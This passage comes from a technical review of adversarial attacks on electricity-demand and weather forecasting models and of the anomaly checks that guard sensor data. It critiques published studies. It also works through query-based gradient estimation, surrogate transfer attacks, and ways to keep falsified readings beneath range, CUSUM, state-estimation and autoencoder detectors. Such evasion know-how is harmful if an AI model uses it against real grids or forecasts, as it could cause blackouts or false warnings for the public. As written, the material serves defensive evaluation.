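An attacker can estimate the gradient from the forecaster's answers, using two queries per reading. The attacker queries the forecaster with one reading raised slightly, then with it lowered by the same amount, and divides the difference between the forecasts by the difference between the two readings to get the slope. For the toy forecaster, queries at 0.1 °F above and below the true reading give forecasts that are 4 MW apart, so the slope is 4 / 0.2 = 20 MW per degree. A full gradient for 24 readings takes 48 queries, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step. A forecasting service that limits or monitors queries would make this slower and easier to notice.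 *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes a query-based method called DGA that misleads forecasters built on large language models without calculating gradients.

The alternative is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and apply it to the target. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can work because models trained for the same task often have similar gradient directions. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a surrogate can give the right perturbation even if the components have the wrong size. The match tends to be closer when the surrogate has the same training data as the target and a similar design. Baronov's group also trained a second network to produce perturbations for time-series classifiers directly. Once trained, this network needs only a single pass and no gradients, but its standard training procedure still needs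 gradients from the target.

Chen's group attacked forecasts of Swiss electricity demand using either a surrogate model or queries to the target. Temperature changes of up to 4 °F raised a recurrent neural network's average error, as a percentage of the true load, from 1.6% to 9.8% with a surrogate and to 11.7% with queries. The surrogate was the same type of model as the target and was trained on the same data, and the group notes that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. A defender who wants to know how much protection secrecy gives should therefore test surrogates trained on data that an outsider could realistically obtain.

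### One reading in many windows

The calculations so far treat each window separately. But a forecaster that runs every hour on the last 24 readings uses each reading in 24 successive windows. The worst perturbations for these windows may require the same reading to be 1 °F too high in one window and 1 °F too low in the next, which an attacker who falsifies a live sensor can't achieve because each reading can have only one value.

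Suppose a variant of the toy forecaster responds to warming, with a weight of +20 on each of the latest 12 readings and −20 on each of the 12 before them. An attacker can raise any single forecast by 480 MW by raising the latest 12 readings by 1 °F and lowering the earlier 12 by 1 °F. To raise every forecast by that much, the attacker would need the noon reading to be too high for the first 12 forecasts that use it and too low for the next 12, which is impossible because the reading has only one value.

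With one false value per hour, the attacker can't keep these forecasts too high over a long period, because the average shift is the average change in the readings multiplied by the sum of the weights, which is zero here. The attacker can still move one forecast a day up by 480 MW and another down by 480 MW by raising the readings for 12 hours and lowering them for the next 12. The average size of the shift is then 240 MW. In the original toy forecaster, all the weights are positive, so raising every reading raises every forecast, and the attacker can sustain the full 480 MW.

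For a linear forecaster, the largest shift in a single forecast depends on the sum of the absolute weights. The largest average shift in one direction over a long period depends on the absolute value of the sum of the weights. A defender should calculate both, because the second limit doesn't apply to an attacker who supplies a whole new window each time, by altering the utility's daily weather forecasts or rewriting the stored record.

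Su and colleagues built this restriction into an attack on neural networks. Their "temporally unified" perturbations assign one change to each timestamp and apply it in every window that contains that timestamp. The attack calculates the gradient of the error for each window with the current perturbation applied, then adds up the gradient values for each timestamp. If raising the noon reading increases the error in 15 windows and reduces it in nine, the total depends on the size of those values as well as the number of windows. The method also adds part of the earlier gradients, a technique called momentum, to keep the search from changing direction too easily. The sign of the accumulated value sets the direction of each step.

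The tests covered three public datasets, on electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic, and four neural networks of different designs. Each network used 96 readings to predict the next 96. The budget allowed each reading to change by up to 10%, which is much more than a thermometer's rated error. The size of the allowed change also depends on the unit. A temperature of 90 °F could change by 9 °F, but the same temperature written as 32.2 °C could change by only 3.2 °C, or 5.8 °F. If the software standardises the data first, a reading equal to the mean becomes 0 and can't change at all.

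With the restriction in place, an attacker with full knowledge of the model raised the MSE by an average of 10.9% on the transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The increases varied widely between networks. On electricity consumption, one network's MSE rose by 14.8% and another's by 55.6%. When the group attacked one network with perturbations computed on another, the average increases fell to 6.5%, 8.0% and 2.1%. On the traffic data, perturbations computed on TimesNet reduced another network's MSE by 2.7%.

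The drawback of the restriction is clearest in a test of TimesNet on the traffic data. The table gives the increase in MSE and, because squaring exaggerates differences, the increase in its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE).

| Attack on TimesNet, traffic data | Increase in MSE | Increase in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, each window separate | 86% | 36% |
| Strongest attack, each window separate | 105% | 43% |
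| FGSM, one value per timestamp chosen at random | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Accumulated gradients, one value per timestamp | 15.5% | 7.5% |

Most of the apparent damage came from perturbations that gave the same timestamp conflicting values. When Su's group made FGSM consistent by picking one of those values at random for each timestamp, the attack's effect almost disappeared. Accumulating the gradients restored part of it, but the increase in MSE was still only about a seventh of the largest increase without the restriction. The group tested only one network and one dataset, and the attack could lose less of its effect elsewhere. As the toy forecaster shows, it may lose none against a model that responds in the same direction to every reading. Published error figures calculated by attacking each window separately may therefore greatly overstate what someone could do to a live sensor.

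Even the 15.5% comes from a search that uses information a live attacker wouldn't have. The search takes the true future values as its reference, and it chooses the change to the noon reading using windows that include readings from many hours later. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) limits its attacker to a recent window of readings for this reason. The search could also have missed a more damaging perturbation that satisfies the same restriction, so 15.5% isn't an upper limit on the damage.

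## How far small input changes move forecasts

In some published tests, a small change to the inputs increases the forecast error by a few per cent, while in others the error reaches about fifty times its normal size. The tests use different forecasting models and define a small change and an error differently. One of the earliest, from 2019, is still the easiest to interpret because it measures the change in degrees and the error as a share of demand.

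### Swiss electricity demand

Chen and colleagues trained three neural networks to predict Switzerland's hourly electricity demand from past demand, the calendar, weather indicators and temperature forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. One was a feed-forward network, which receives the whole input window at once. The other two were recurrent networks, which process the window hour by hour, and one of these was an LSTM, which retains information for longer. The attacker could change only the temperature forecasts, each by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C).

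On clean data, the three networks had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 1.5% to 1.7%. The MAPE rose to 9.0% to 12.7% when the attacker computed the changes on a surrogate model, and to 11.7% to 13.1% when the attacker queried the real forecaster instead. Swiss demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so a 10% error is 650 to 950 MW. With a limit of 5 °F, the recurrent network's errors exceeded 1,200 MW at some hours, compared with shifts of more than 500 MW at 1 °F.

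Chen's group then fed the false forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators and a total capacity of 11,900 MW. Each day, the simulated operator used the forecast to decide which generators to run the next day, with a reserve of 3% of the forecast demand. If those generators couldn't meet the real demand, the operator disconnected some customers, which is called load shedding.

A 3% reserve covers the networks' ordinary errors but not those caused by the attacks. If demand will peak at 9,000 MW but the false forecast is 8,000 MW, the operator schedules 8,000 MW plus a reserve of 240 MW, which can leave the system 760 MW short. On one simulated day, a falsely low forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off while real demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

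Temperature changes of up to 4 °F caused load shedding on 27% of the 70 test days with the surrogate attack and 31% with the query attack. On 86% to 90% of days, the scheduled generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow demand. The table of these failures omits results for clean forecasts, so it doesn't show how many would have happened anyway. Attacks that raised the forecast did less harm, although on some days the extra cost was four or five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000.

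The simulation is much simpler than a real grid because it has no transmission lines and the operator can use only the generators scheduled the day before. Chen's group expected added constraints to increase the damage. But a real operator can revise the forecast during the day or buy power from a neighbouring country, which would reduce it. The load-shedding figures therefore show how a false forecast can lead to a blackout, but they don't measure how often this would happen in Switzerland.

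The surrogate attack also relied on the utility's own training data, and the query attack relied on access to its forecaster. The group plotted the true and altered temperatures and judged them similar enough to escape an operator's notice, but ran no automatic check on them.

### Large pretrained forecasters

The Swiss networks were trained on one country's data. Researchers have since built time-series foundation models, which are trained on data from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including road traffic, solar power, weather and daily births in the US. Each model received 128 past values of a series and predicted the next ones. The attacker changed those past values directly, whereas Chen's attacker could change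 only a related quantity.

The attacker could alter the latest 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the window. Each change could be at most ε times the variance of the window, where ε was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The physical size of the changes is hard to recover because variance is in squared units. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °F, the smallest ε allows changes of 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 °F. In Celsius, the same temperatures have a standard deviation of 2.8 °C and a variance of 7.7, so the limit is 1.9 °C, or 3.5 °F. If the software standardises each window first, the variance is 1 and the limit is a quarter of a standard deviation, or 1.25 °F. In all three cases, even the smallest ε allows changes larger than the rated error of a thermometer accurate to 1 °F.

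The table gives the average percentage increase in error over all these budgets, as a range across the eight datasets. The white-box attack was PGD. The black-box attack was SimBA, which tries changes in random order and keeps those that increase the error.

| Model | Increase in error, white-box | Increase in error, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1,459% to 4,879% | 96% to 399% |
| Moirai | 31% to 163% | 6% to 72% |
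| TimeMoE | 4% to 81% | 37% to 160% |
| UniTS | 6% to 146% | −1% to 23% |
| Chronos | Not tested | 5% to 111% |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 52% to 250% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this score inconsistently. Their printed procedure compares the attacked forecast with the model's own clean forecast, which makes the clean error zero and the percentage meaningless. In their discussion, they treat the score as growth over the ordinary error, and the table presents it that way.

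TimesFM's result is still extreme. Its error on electricity consumption averages 27% of the true values without an attack, and multiplying that by the reported growth gives an error of roughly 760% under attack. Nobody would schedule generators using a forecast several times higher than any demand on record, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would have to cause a much smaller error.

The group's targeted attacks are closer to what such an attacker would want. The targets were altered versions of the model's forecast, for example doubled, halved or with a steady drift added. White-box attacks reduced the distance between TimesFM's forecast and these targets by 58% to 80%. When the target changed only part of the forecast, the distance fell by only 27% to 47% for TimesFM, and the forecasts of UniTS and TimeMoE ended up further from the target than without an attack.

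The black-box attack did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD, the white-box attack, on all eight datasets. PGD must therefore have missed more damaging changes, and TimeMoE is less robust than it looks in the white-box results. TimeMoE routes each input through a selection of smaller networks, and the group suspects that this routing disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert readings into discrete categories, which rules out standard gradient attacks, so the group ran only black-box attacks on them. The results for these two models are not comparable with the white-box results for the other four.

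UniTS did best against the black-box attack and well against PGD. Zhang's group attributes this to UniTS's training on several tasks at once, but the six models differ in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the cause. The group also observes that the more accurate models were often more vulnerable. UniTS is an exception. Its error on clean data was no higher than TimesFM's on four of the eight datasets, so a model can be accurate without being as vulnerable as TimesFM.

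Using a simpler model doesn't prevent these attacks either. Feng and colleagues attacked a transformer, PatchTST, and a linear forecaster, DLinear, with the same budget. On electricity consumption data, their strongest attack reduced the distance between the forecast and the attack's target by 38% for PatchTST and 41% for DLinear.

The foundation models' forecasts were most sensitive to the latest readings. An attacker on a live sensor would therefore not have to wait for false values to fill the window, as they would with the toy forecaster, which weights every hour equally. Extending the window from 128 to 512 readings improved accuracy on clean data but raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. In that test the attacker could always change half of the window, so the number of false readings also rose, from 64 to 256. An attacker who controlled a fixed number of readings might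 gain less from the longer window.

### Altering fewer than one reading in ten

Zhang's attacker always changed at least a quarter of the window. *INTARG*, the 2026 attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, alters fewer than 10% of time steps and tries to choose those where a change does the most harm. The group tested it on minute-by-minute electricity use in one household and in 25 houses in Austin, Texas. The attacker has white-box access to a neural network that predicts the next value, but sees only recent data.

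At each step, the attack alters the input only if the current prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a set probability, is among the widest 10% of recent intervals. A wide interval normally means the model is uncertain, and the group itself explains that its intervals widen when demand is volatile and narrow when it is stable. The attack therefore alters inputs when the forecaster is least certain, although the group describes these as the moments when the model is most confident.

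The headline increase in error of "up to 2.42×" is for the Austin houses, and the equivalent for the single household is 2.17×. Both figures compare the attack with another attack that ignores uncertainty, rather than with clean data. The RMSE covers only the time steps that each attack altered, and the paper gives no clean RMSE for those steps.

An attack can look powerful in terms of RMSE just because it targets hours that are hard to forecast. Suppose a forecaster is normally wrong by 20 MW in calm hours and 200 MW in volatile ones, and an attack adds 50 MW to the error in any hour. Attacking calm hours gives an RMSE of 70 MW, while attacking volatile hours gives 250 MW. The second attack appears 3.6 times as damaging, although both add 50 MW to the error.

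The published figures suggest that most of the gap in error between the selective FGSM attack and the comparison attack existed before anyone altered a reading. On the household data, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, tripling the budget from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the selective attack's RMSE only from 0.253 to 0.297, while the comparison attack's RMSE doubled from 0.117 to 0.237. Extending a straight line through each pair back to a budget of zero gives about 0.23 for the selected steps and 0.06 for the others. The conclusion holds if those values are roughly the clean errors, but the estimate is crude because an attack's effect may level off as the budget grows. Calculating the clean RMSE on the same steps would settle the question.

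The group also tested whether a detector could recognise the altered inputs. The detector flags inputs whose position relative to their neighbours is unusual. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged steps that the attacker altered, and recall, the share of altered steps that the detector flags. For FGSM with a budget of 0.05 on the household data, F1 was 0.369 against the comparison attack and 0.165 against the selective one. On the Austin data the drop was smaller, from 0.279 to 0.226.

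An F1 of 0.165 is very low. If the attacker alters 10% of steps, a detector that flags every step would score higher, with an F1 of 0.18 (precision 0.1, recall 1). The group reports that its detector caught many altered steps but also flagged many clean ones. So the evidence that selective attacks are hard to detect is stronger than the evidence that they do more damage, though it comes from a single detector.

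### False observations in weather forecasts

Chen's attacker changed the temperature forecasts after a provider had produced them. An attacker could also alter the observations that the provider's weather model starts from. Several AI weather models now compete with traditional simulations of atmospheric physics. They take the current state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predict the state a few hours later, and feed that prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

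*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google model. GenCast starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in 40 steps, so two runs on the same data give different forecasts. Calculating a gradient through all 40 steps takes too much computing power, so the attack approximates them with two. It repeats the calculation 50 times with new noise so that the perturbation doesn't depend on a single noise sample.

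The limit on the attacker's noise is based on uncertainty that weather services already accept. Instruments don't sit exactly on the grid points, so a procedure called data assimilation combines their readings with a previous short forecast to estimate the current state. The difference between that forecast and the estimate is the background error. Imgrund and colleagues limited the noise to 0.25% of this error's standard deviation. They consider this a cautious estimate of what someone controlling one weather satellite could do, since about 100 satellites contribute data.

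The tests covered 100 places chosen at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centres, with false data entered two days before the target time. At the full budget, the attack raised the forecast by an average of 24.6 °C for temperature, 30.7 metres per second for wind, or 221 mm for rainfall over 12 hours. In most cities, forecasters would question a temperature 24.6 °C above normal. The smaller budgets are more worrying, because noise of about 0.08% was enough on average to produce a forecast of extreme heat or wind, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain.

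Two earlier attack methods, designed for image generators and robots, never pushed wind or rain forecasts into the extreme range within the same budget. If the group had relied on those methods, GenCast would have seemed fairly safe.

The attack could also hide real events. False data entered two and a half days before the peak stopped GenCast from predicting heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan (2020) in the target region and moved its predicted path for Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. For the European heatwave of 2006, the attack lowered the forecast for the area around the North Sea so far, to between 5 and 10 °C, that it would look suspicious.

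The experiments limit the standard deviation of the noise in each variable across the whole grid, but not how many grid points the attacker changes, so the attacker needs a little influence everywhere. The group summarizes this budget as changing less than 0.1% of measurements, which is easy to misread as a limit on the number of points. It considers such broad influence realistic because a satellite in polar orbit passes over the whole planet about every 12 hours. But the attack edits the grid after assimilation, while a real attacker could change only the raw observations that go into it. Whether a chosen pattern would survive being combined with data from all the other sources remains untested.

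White-box access is a more reasonable assumption for weather models than for a utility's private forecaster, because developers have published the parameters of many leading weather models. Without the parameters, an attacker who needed 1,000 queries would wait about 500 days if the system issued a forecast every 12 hours. Weather services also update their forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep supplying false data until people had acted on the forecast.

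Imgrund's group tested detection under conditions that favoured the defender, who knew the exact amount of natural noise. A statistical test for excess variance detected the attack about 3% of the time for wind and temperature and 0.2% for rain. The group concludes that statistical detection isn't viable, but one test can't support so broad a conclusion. The test measures only the total amount of noise, which the attack keeps small. It doesn't check for patterns, and an attacker's changes have a pattern that natural errors lack.

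Comparisons with random noise need similar care. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked another AI weather model, FourCastNet, with full knowledge of its parameters. Adding random noise to FourCastNet's starting data barely changes its forecasts. The researchers report that they changed the forecast substantially with perturbations whose total size was 57% of that noise when they altered temperature worldwide, and 11% when they altered it only over South America.

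The random noise, however, covered all 20 of the model's variables over the whole globe, while the attacks made smaller total changes to far fewer values. The worldwide attack altered only one variable, so a typical altered value changed about 2.5 times as much as under random noise (0.565 × √20). The South American attack altered only the temperature values in its patch, about one in 346 of all input values, so the typical change there was about twice the noise (0.105 × √346). A fairer control would add random noise of the same size as each attack to the same variable and region.

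The regional attack also fell short. It changed the South American forecast, but the resulting temperatures didn't resemble the target Arif and colleagues chose. They suggest that the model mixes information from neighbouring regions, which weakens the effect of a local change. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for such local targets. The attack splits the weather data into components that vary at different scales in space and time and limits how much each can change, which keeps the false input close to the original.

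Later work has extended these attacks to systems that use weather forecasts as input. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes a method for altering forecasts so that a separate program predicts a false path for a tropical cyclone. Most such programs don't provide gradients to guide the attack, and the false path must not zigzag conspicuously. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to generate physically plausible perturbations and repeats the argument that ordinary observation errors can hide small changes.

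### Comparing the results

The table compares the main results. The errors under attack for the two foundation models are estimates, calculated by multiplying the clean error by the average growth in error. Feng's group measured the distance to a chosen target instead of the forecast error, so its results don't fit the columns.

| Study | Input altered | Budget | Clean error | Result under attack | Attacker's knowledge |
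|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Temperature forecasts | 4 °F | MAPE 1.5–1.7% | MAPE 9.0–13.1% | Model type and training data, or queries |
| Zhang and colleagues: TimesFM, electricity | Past consumption, latest 25–100% of the window | 0.25–1 × variance; physical size unclear | 27% of the true values | About 760% white-box, 66% black-box | Full, or queries only |
| Zhang and colleagues: UniTS, electricity | As above | As above | 28% of the true values | About 33% white-box, 28% black-box | Full, or queries only |
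| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues: household, FGSM | Recent readings, under 10% of time steps | 5% of the observed range | Not reported | RMSE 0.253 on a 0–1 scale, altered steps only | Full |
| Imgrund and colleagues | All variables on the weather grid | 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation | Not reported | Average shift of 24.6 °C, 30.7 m/s or 221 mm | Full |
| Arif and colleagues | Temperature, worldwide or over South America | 57% or 11% of the total size of random noise | Not reported | Shown as maps | Full |

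Only the Swiss study gives both a perturbation budget in degrees and the error before and after the attack. Its networks' errors grew six- to eightfold, while UniTS's error on electricity consumption grew by less than a fifth under a white-box attack. UniTS isn't necessarily safer for a utility, because its error started at 28%, on a different dataset, so an extra five percentage points was a small relative increase. The same five points would quadruple a forecaster's usual error of 1.6% and exceed the 3% reserve in Chen's simulated grid.

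## What anomaly checks measure and what they miss

The Swiss tests included no automatic check on the inputs, so they don't show how much damage such a check would have prevented. Most checks compare each reading with a reference, such as a fixed limit, an earlier reading, another sensor or a prediction, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the check can avoid an alarm by keeping the difference below the threshold. The reference and threshold therefore determine how much an attacker can change unnoticed.

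### Range and rate limits

A range limit flags any reported reading y outside fixed bounds:

alarm if y < minimum or y > maximum

A range check catches broken sensors and crude falsification, but it misses any false value that a true reading could also take. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) simulated a chemical reactor that normally runs at 2,700 kPa and is unsafe above 3,000 kPa. Their attacker controlled one sensor at a time and could report any value within that sensor's range. When the pressure sensor reported its minimum, the controller let the real pressure rise above 3,000 kPa after about 20 hours. Extreme values from two other sensors never made the reactor unsafe. All these values passed the range check, so the harm depended on how the controller used each channel.

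A rate-of-change limit R compares each reading with the one before it:

alarm if |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| > R

A rate-of-change limit catches sudden jumps. The suspicious Paris readings rose by 6.1 °C (11 °F) in half an hour, so a limit of 8 °F per half hour would have flagged them. The limit also restricts how sharply an attacker can alternate between high and low values. Suppose the true temperature is constant, the budget is 1 °F, the rate limit R is 0.5 °F per hour, and the toy forecaster's weights alternate between +20 and −20. Without the rate limit, the worst perturbation alternately raises and lowers the readings by 1 °F, which moves the forecast by 480 MW. With the limit, neighbouring readings can differ by only 0.5 °F, so each of the 12 pairs adds at most 20 × 0.5 = 10 MW and the worst shift falls to 120 MW.

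The same limit gives almost no protection to the original toy forecaster, whose weights are all +20. The attacker raises the readings by 0.5 °F in the first hour and by 1 °F from the second hour on. Once every reading in the 24-hour window is raised by 1 °F, the forecast is 480 MW too high. If a provider delivers all 24 values at once and the check compares only values within the delivery, the attacker can raise them all by 1 °F from the start.

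The 120 MW figure also depends on a very tight limit. Outdoor temperatures can rise by several degrees an hour on a summer morning, so an operator might have to set R at 5 °F. An alternating perturbation of 1 °F changes by 2 °F from one hour to the next, so it would not raise an alarm on a day when the true temperature moves by 3 °F an hour or less.

### Agreement between sensors

Two thermometers in the same place should agree, so an operator can raise an alarm when their readings differ by more than a threshold. This catches a fault in either one, as well as an attacker who alters only one of them by more than the threshold allows.

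Power-grid operators apply the same idea to thousands of meters through state estimation, which finds the condition of the network that best fits all the readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, used the linear version:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, converts the state x into the readings that the meters should show. There are more meters than unknowns, so no state fits every reading exactly. The operator calculates the weighted least-squares estimate x̂, in which the matrix W gives accurate meters more influence:

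x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings, z, and the readings that the estimated state would produce, Hx̂. The check raises an alarm if the L2 norm of the residual exceeds a threshold τ.

Now suppose an attacker picks any list of errors c for the state and adds Hc to the readings. Because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW multiplied by H is the identity matrix, the new estimate is:

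(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

The new residual is:

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is wrong by exactly c, but the residual is unchanged, so neither a lower threshold nor any other test that uses only the residual can detect the error. Earlier methods for finding bad measurements assumed that bad readings make the residuals large. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that this assumption is false for changes of this form.

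Three thermometers in one room illustrate the result. The only unknown is the room temperature, so H is a column of three ones, and with equally accurate thermometers x̂ is the average. If they read 70.2, 69.9 and 70.2 °F, the average is 70.1 °F and the residuals are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 °F. Adding 3 °F to all three raises the average to 73.1 °F and leaves the residuals unchanged. Adding 3 °F to the first thermometer alone gives residuals of 2.1, −1.2 and −0.9 °F. Their L2 norm is 2.6 °F, well above a threshold of 1 °F. That threshold would be reasonable if each thermometer's random errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 °F, since about 4% of sets of readings would then cause a false alarm.

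An attacker who controls only two of the three thermometers can't shift all three readings equally, so every change affects the anomaly check's result. The effect can still be too small to trigger the alarm. With a threshold of 1 °F and no random errors, the attacker can raise both readings by 1.2 °F and shift the average of the three by 0.8 °F.

In a large grid the attacker doesn't need to change every meter, because each reading depends on only a few of the unknowns and most entries of Hc can be zero. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. In most cases, changing 10 meters was enough to put a chosen error into one state variable. But the attacker has to change particular meters and know H, which Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge is hard to obtain. The equations of a real grid are also nonlinear, so the cancellation is exact only for very small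 changes, and a large change of the form Hc may be detectable.

### Forecast residuals

The simplest check on a forecast looks at one residual at a time, with ŷ as the predicted value:

r = y − ŷ; alarm if |r| > τ

It can catch a value that is plausible in general but not at that moment, such as the 46 °F reading in the cold store. A range limit wide enough for normal variation might have missed it.

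Niu, Li and Sun (2018), in *Dynamic Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Smart Grid*, used a recurrent neural network to predict the next readings in a simulated grid and raised an alarm when the actual readings differed too much. They worried that an attacker might copy the readings from a real event, such as a generator failure, and replay them. The copied readings agree with one another, so a check on agreement alone can miss them. Because the network's predictions might also miss replayed readings, they gave it data on computer traffic as well. Replayed readings can also defeat tests that compare the statistical distributions of current and past readings. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020) lists two such methods that fail if the replayed history has the same distribution as the current data.

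Even when the prediction is perfect, an attacker who knows the prediction can keep every reading within the threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 °F and the true temperature matches the prediction, the attacker can raise each of the toy forecaster's 24 readings by 1.5 °F, which moves the forecast by 720 MW. The check ignores earlier deviations, so the attacker can repeat the same small deviation indefinitely.

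### Adding up small residuals

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, gives the check a memory. Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos, in *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, call it the most prominent threshold-based method for detecting attacks on control systems. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each residual:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b); alarm if S > τ

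The allowance b is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the total keeps falling back to zero when nothing is wrong. With b = 0.3 °F and τ = 3 °F, a steady residual of 1.3 °F adds 1 °F to the total at every step. The total reaches 3 °F after the third step and 4 °F after the fourth, which exceeds τ and raises the alarm. A single-step check with a threshold of 1.5 °F would not raise an alarm for this residual.

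A steady residual of 0.3 °F adds nothing to the total, so CUSUM never detects it. An attacker can also use a larger residual for a limited time. Cárdenas and colleagues show that a steady residual of τ/n + b stays hidden for n steps. With the values above, that is 1.3 °F for three hours or 0.425 °F for a full day. More generally, residuals can add up to at most τ + n × b over n steps without detection. For the toy forecaster's 24-hour window, this limit is 3 + 24 × 0.3 = 10.2 °F, so the forecast can move by at most 20 × 10.2 = 204 MW, however the attacker divides the total across the hours.

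The allowance b leaves room for random errors, but an attacker who sets the reported value exactly has none and can use the whole allowance for the attack. Reducing b would limit the attacker, but if b falls below the average size of the ordinary residuals, the total rises steadily and false alarms become routine. Raising τ reduces false alarms but slows detection. In the simulated reactor, false alarms fell exponentially as τ rose, while detection time grew only in proportion to it. High thresholds were practical there because the reactor took at least ten hours to become unsafe, and they would be less practical for a faster process. Cárdenas and colleagues chose thresholds that gave no false alarms in 1,000 runs of 40 hours and still caught unconcealed attacks within a couple of hours.

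*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) also recommends using past measurements, particularly to detect small, persistent changes. But CUSUM's advantage depends on where the predicted value comes from.

### Where the reference comes from

The 204 MW limit assumes that the prediction follows the true temperature. Suppose the operator instead predicts that each reading will equal the last reported one, which is reasonable when the temperature changes slowly. If the true temperature is constant and the attacker raises the reported value by another 0.3 °F every hour, each residual is 0.3 °F and S stays at zero. After a day, the reported temperature is 7.2 °F too high. The 24 errors in the forecaster's window, from 0.3 to 7.2 °F, add up to 90 °F and raise the forecast by 1,800 MW, and the attacker can continue the drift the next day.

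A check that compares each reading with the previous one from the same sensor can miss an attack because each false reading becomes the reference for the next. A neural network that predicts the temperature from the last 24 reported values can have the same problem, even if it is much more accurate on clean data. Avoiding this problem requires a reference that does not depend on the sensor's current or earlier readings.

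*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of reference: an autoregressive model, which predicts a reading from a weighted sum of recent readings, and a model that also used the commands sent to the equipment. In a simulation of grid frequency, the attacker manipulated the equipment while the frequency readings stayed true. The frequency could drift about ten times as far without an alarm when the reference used only past readings, because such a reference can follow a gradual drift whether the drift is real or false.

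For the level of a water tank, physics supplies a better prediction:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

The volumes of water that flow in and out during a time step determine how much the water level should change. If the check starts each step from the reading of the sensor under test, a small false change in one step carries over to the next. An operator can avoid this by starting from a level that another instrument has confirmed and adding up the flows from there, but errors in the flow measurements then accumulate.

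Other channels help only if the attacker doesn't control them. Using data from a working US water utility, Urbina and colleagues added a second, closely correlated signal to an autoregressive model, which reduced the false change an attacker could make to the first signal. They assumed that the attacker had compromised only one of the two signals. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the connection between two stages of a water-treatment process to detect attacks downstream from where they occurred. Zizzo's simulated attacker controlled the actuator states that the forecaster used, which was enough to hide an overflow. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the model predicts while the process does something else, so the residuals stay at zero apart from noise.

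### Reconstruction error

Writing an equation for every tank and pump takes a lot of work, and some relations between sensors are unknown. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns such relations from data. Its first part, the encoder E, compresses a set of readings y into a shorter list of numbers called a code. The second part, the decoder D, tries to rebuild the original readings from the code. Developers train both parts on normal data to make the difference as small as possible. The check uses that difference, the reconstruction error:

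alarm if ‖y − D(E(y))‖² > τ

The code has too few numbers to store every possible combination of readings, so the network learns to rebuild the combinations that occur in normal operation. If a pump is off but the flow sensor downstream reports its usual flow, the rebuilt readings will probably differ from the reported ones, even though each value is within its range.

The reference D(E(y)) comes entirely from the readings under test. For example, a very simple autoencoder for the three thermometers could encode the readings as their average and decode by copying that average three times. Its reconstruction errors would equal the least-squares residuals, so it would miss a shared offset of 3 °F. A real autoencoder is nonlinear and would probably reconstruct temperatures far outside its training data badly, so it also works as a rough range limit. But it won't raise an alarm for false readings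 that fit the normal pattern, including a complete set copied from a quiet day. Erba's group exploited this weakness in its concealment attacks.

Autoencoders tend to remove random noise, because the noise in one sensor is little help in predicting the noise in the others, and the short code they compress readings into can't store it all. An attacker who uses one to generate false readings may therefore produce data that are too smooth. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) tested three neural-network methods of generating false grid data on simulated grids with 14 and 118 nodes. The attacker had past readings but no model of the grid, and could replace all the current readings. The standard residual check flagged only 1% to 5% of the false data, about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean data.

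The typical false reading set had a total squared residual between 4 and 44 times smaller than normal. The standard check looks only for residuals that are too large, so Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower threshold:

alarm if J < τ₁ or J > τ₂

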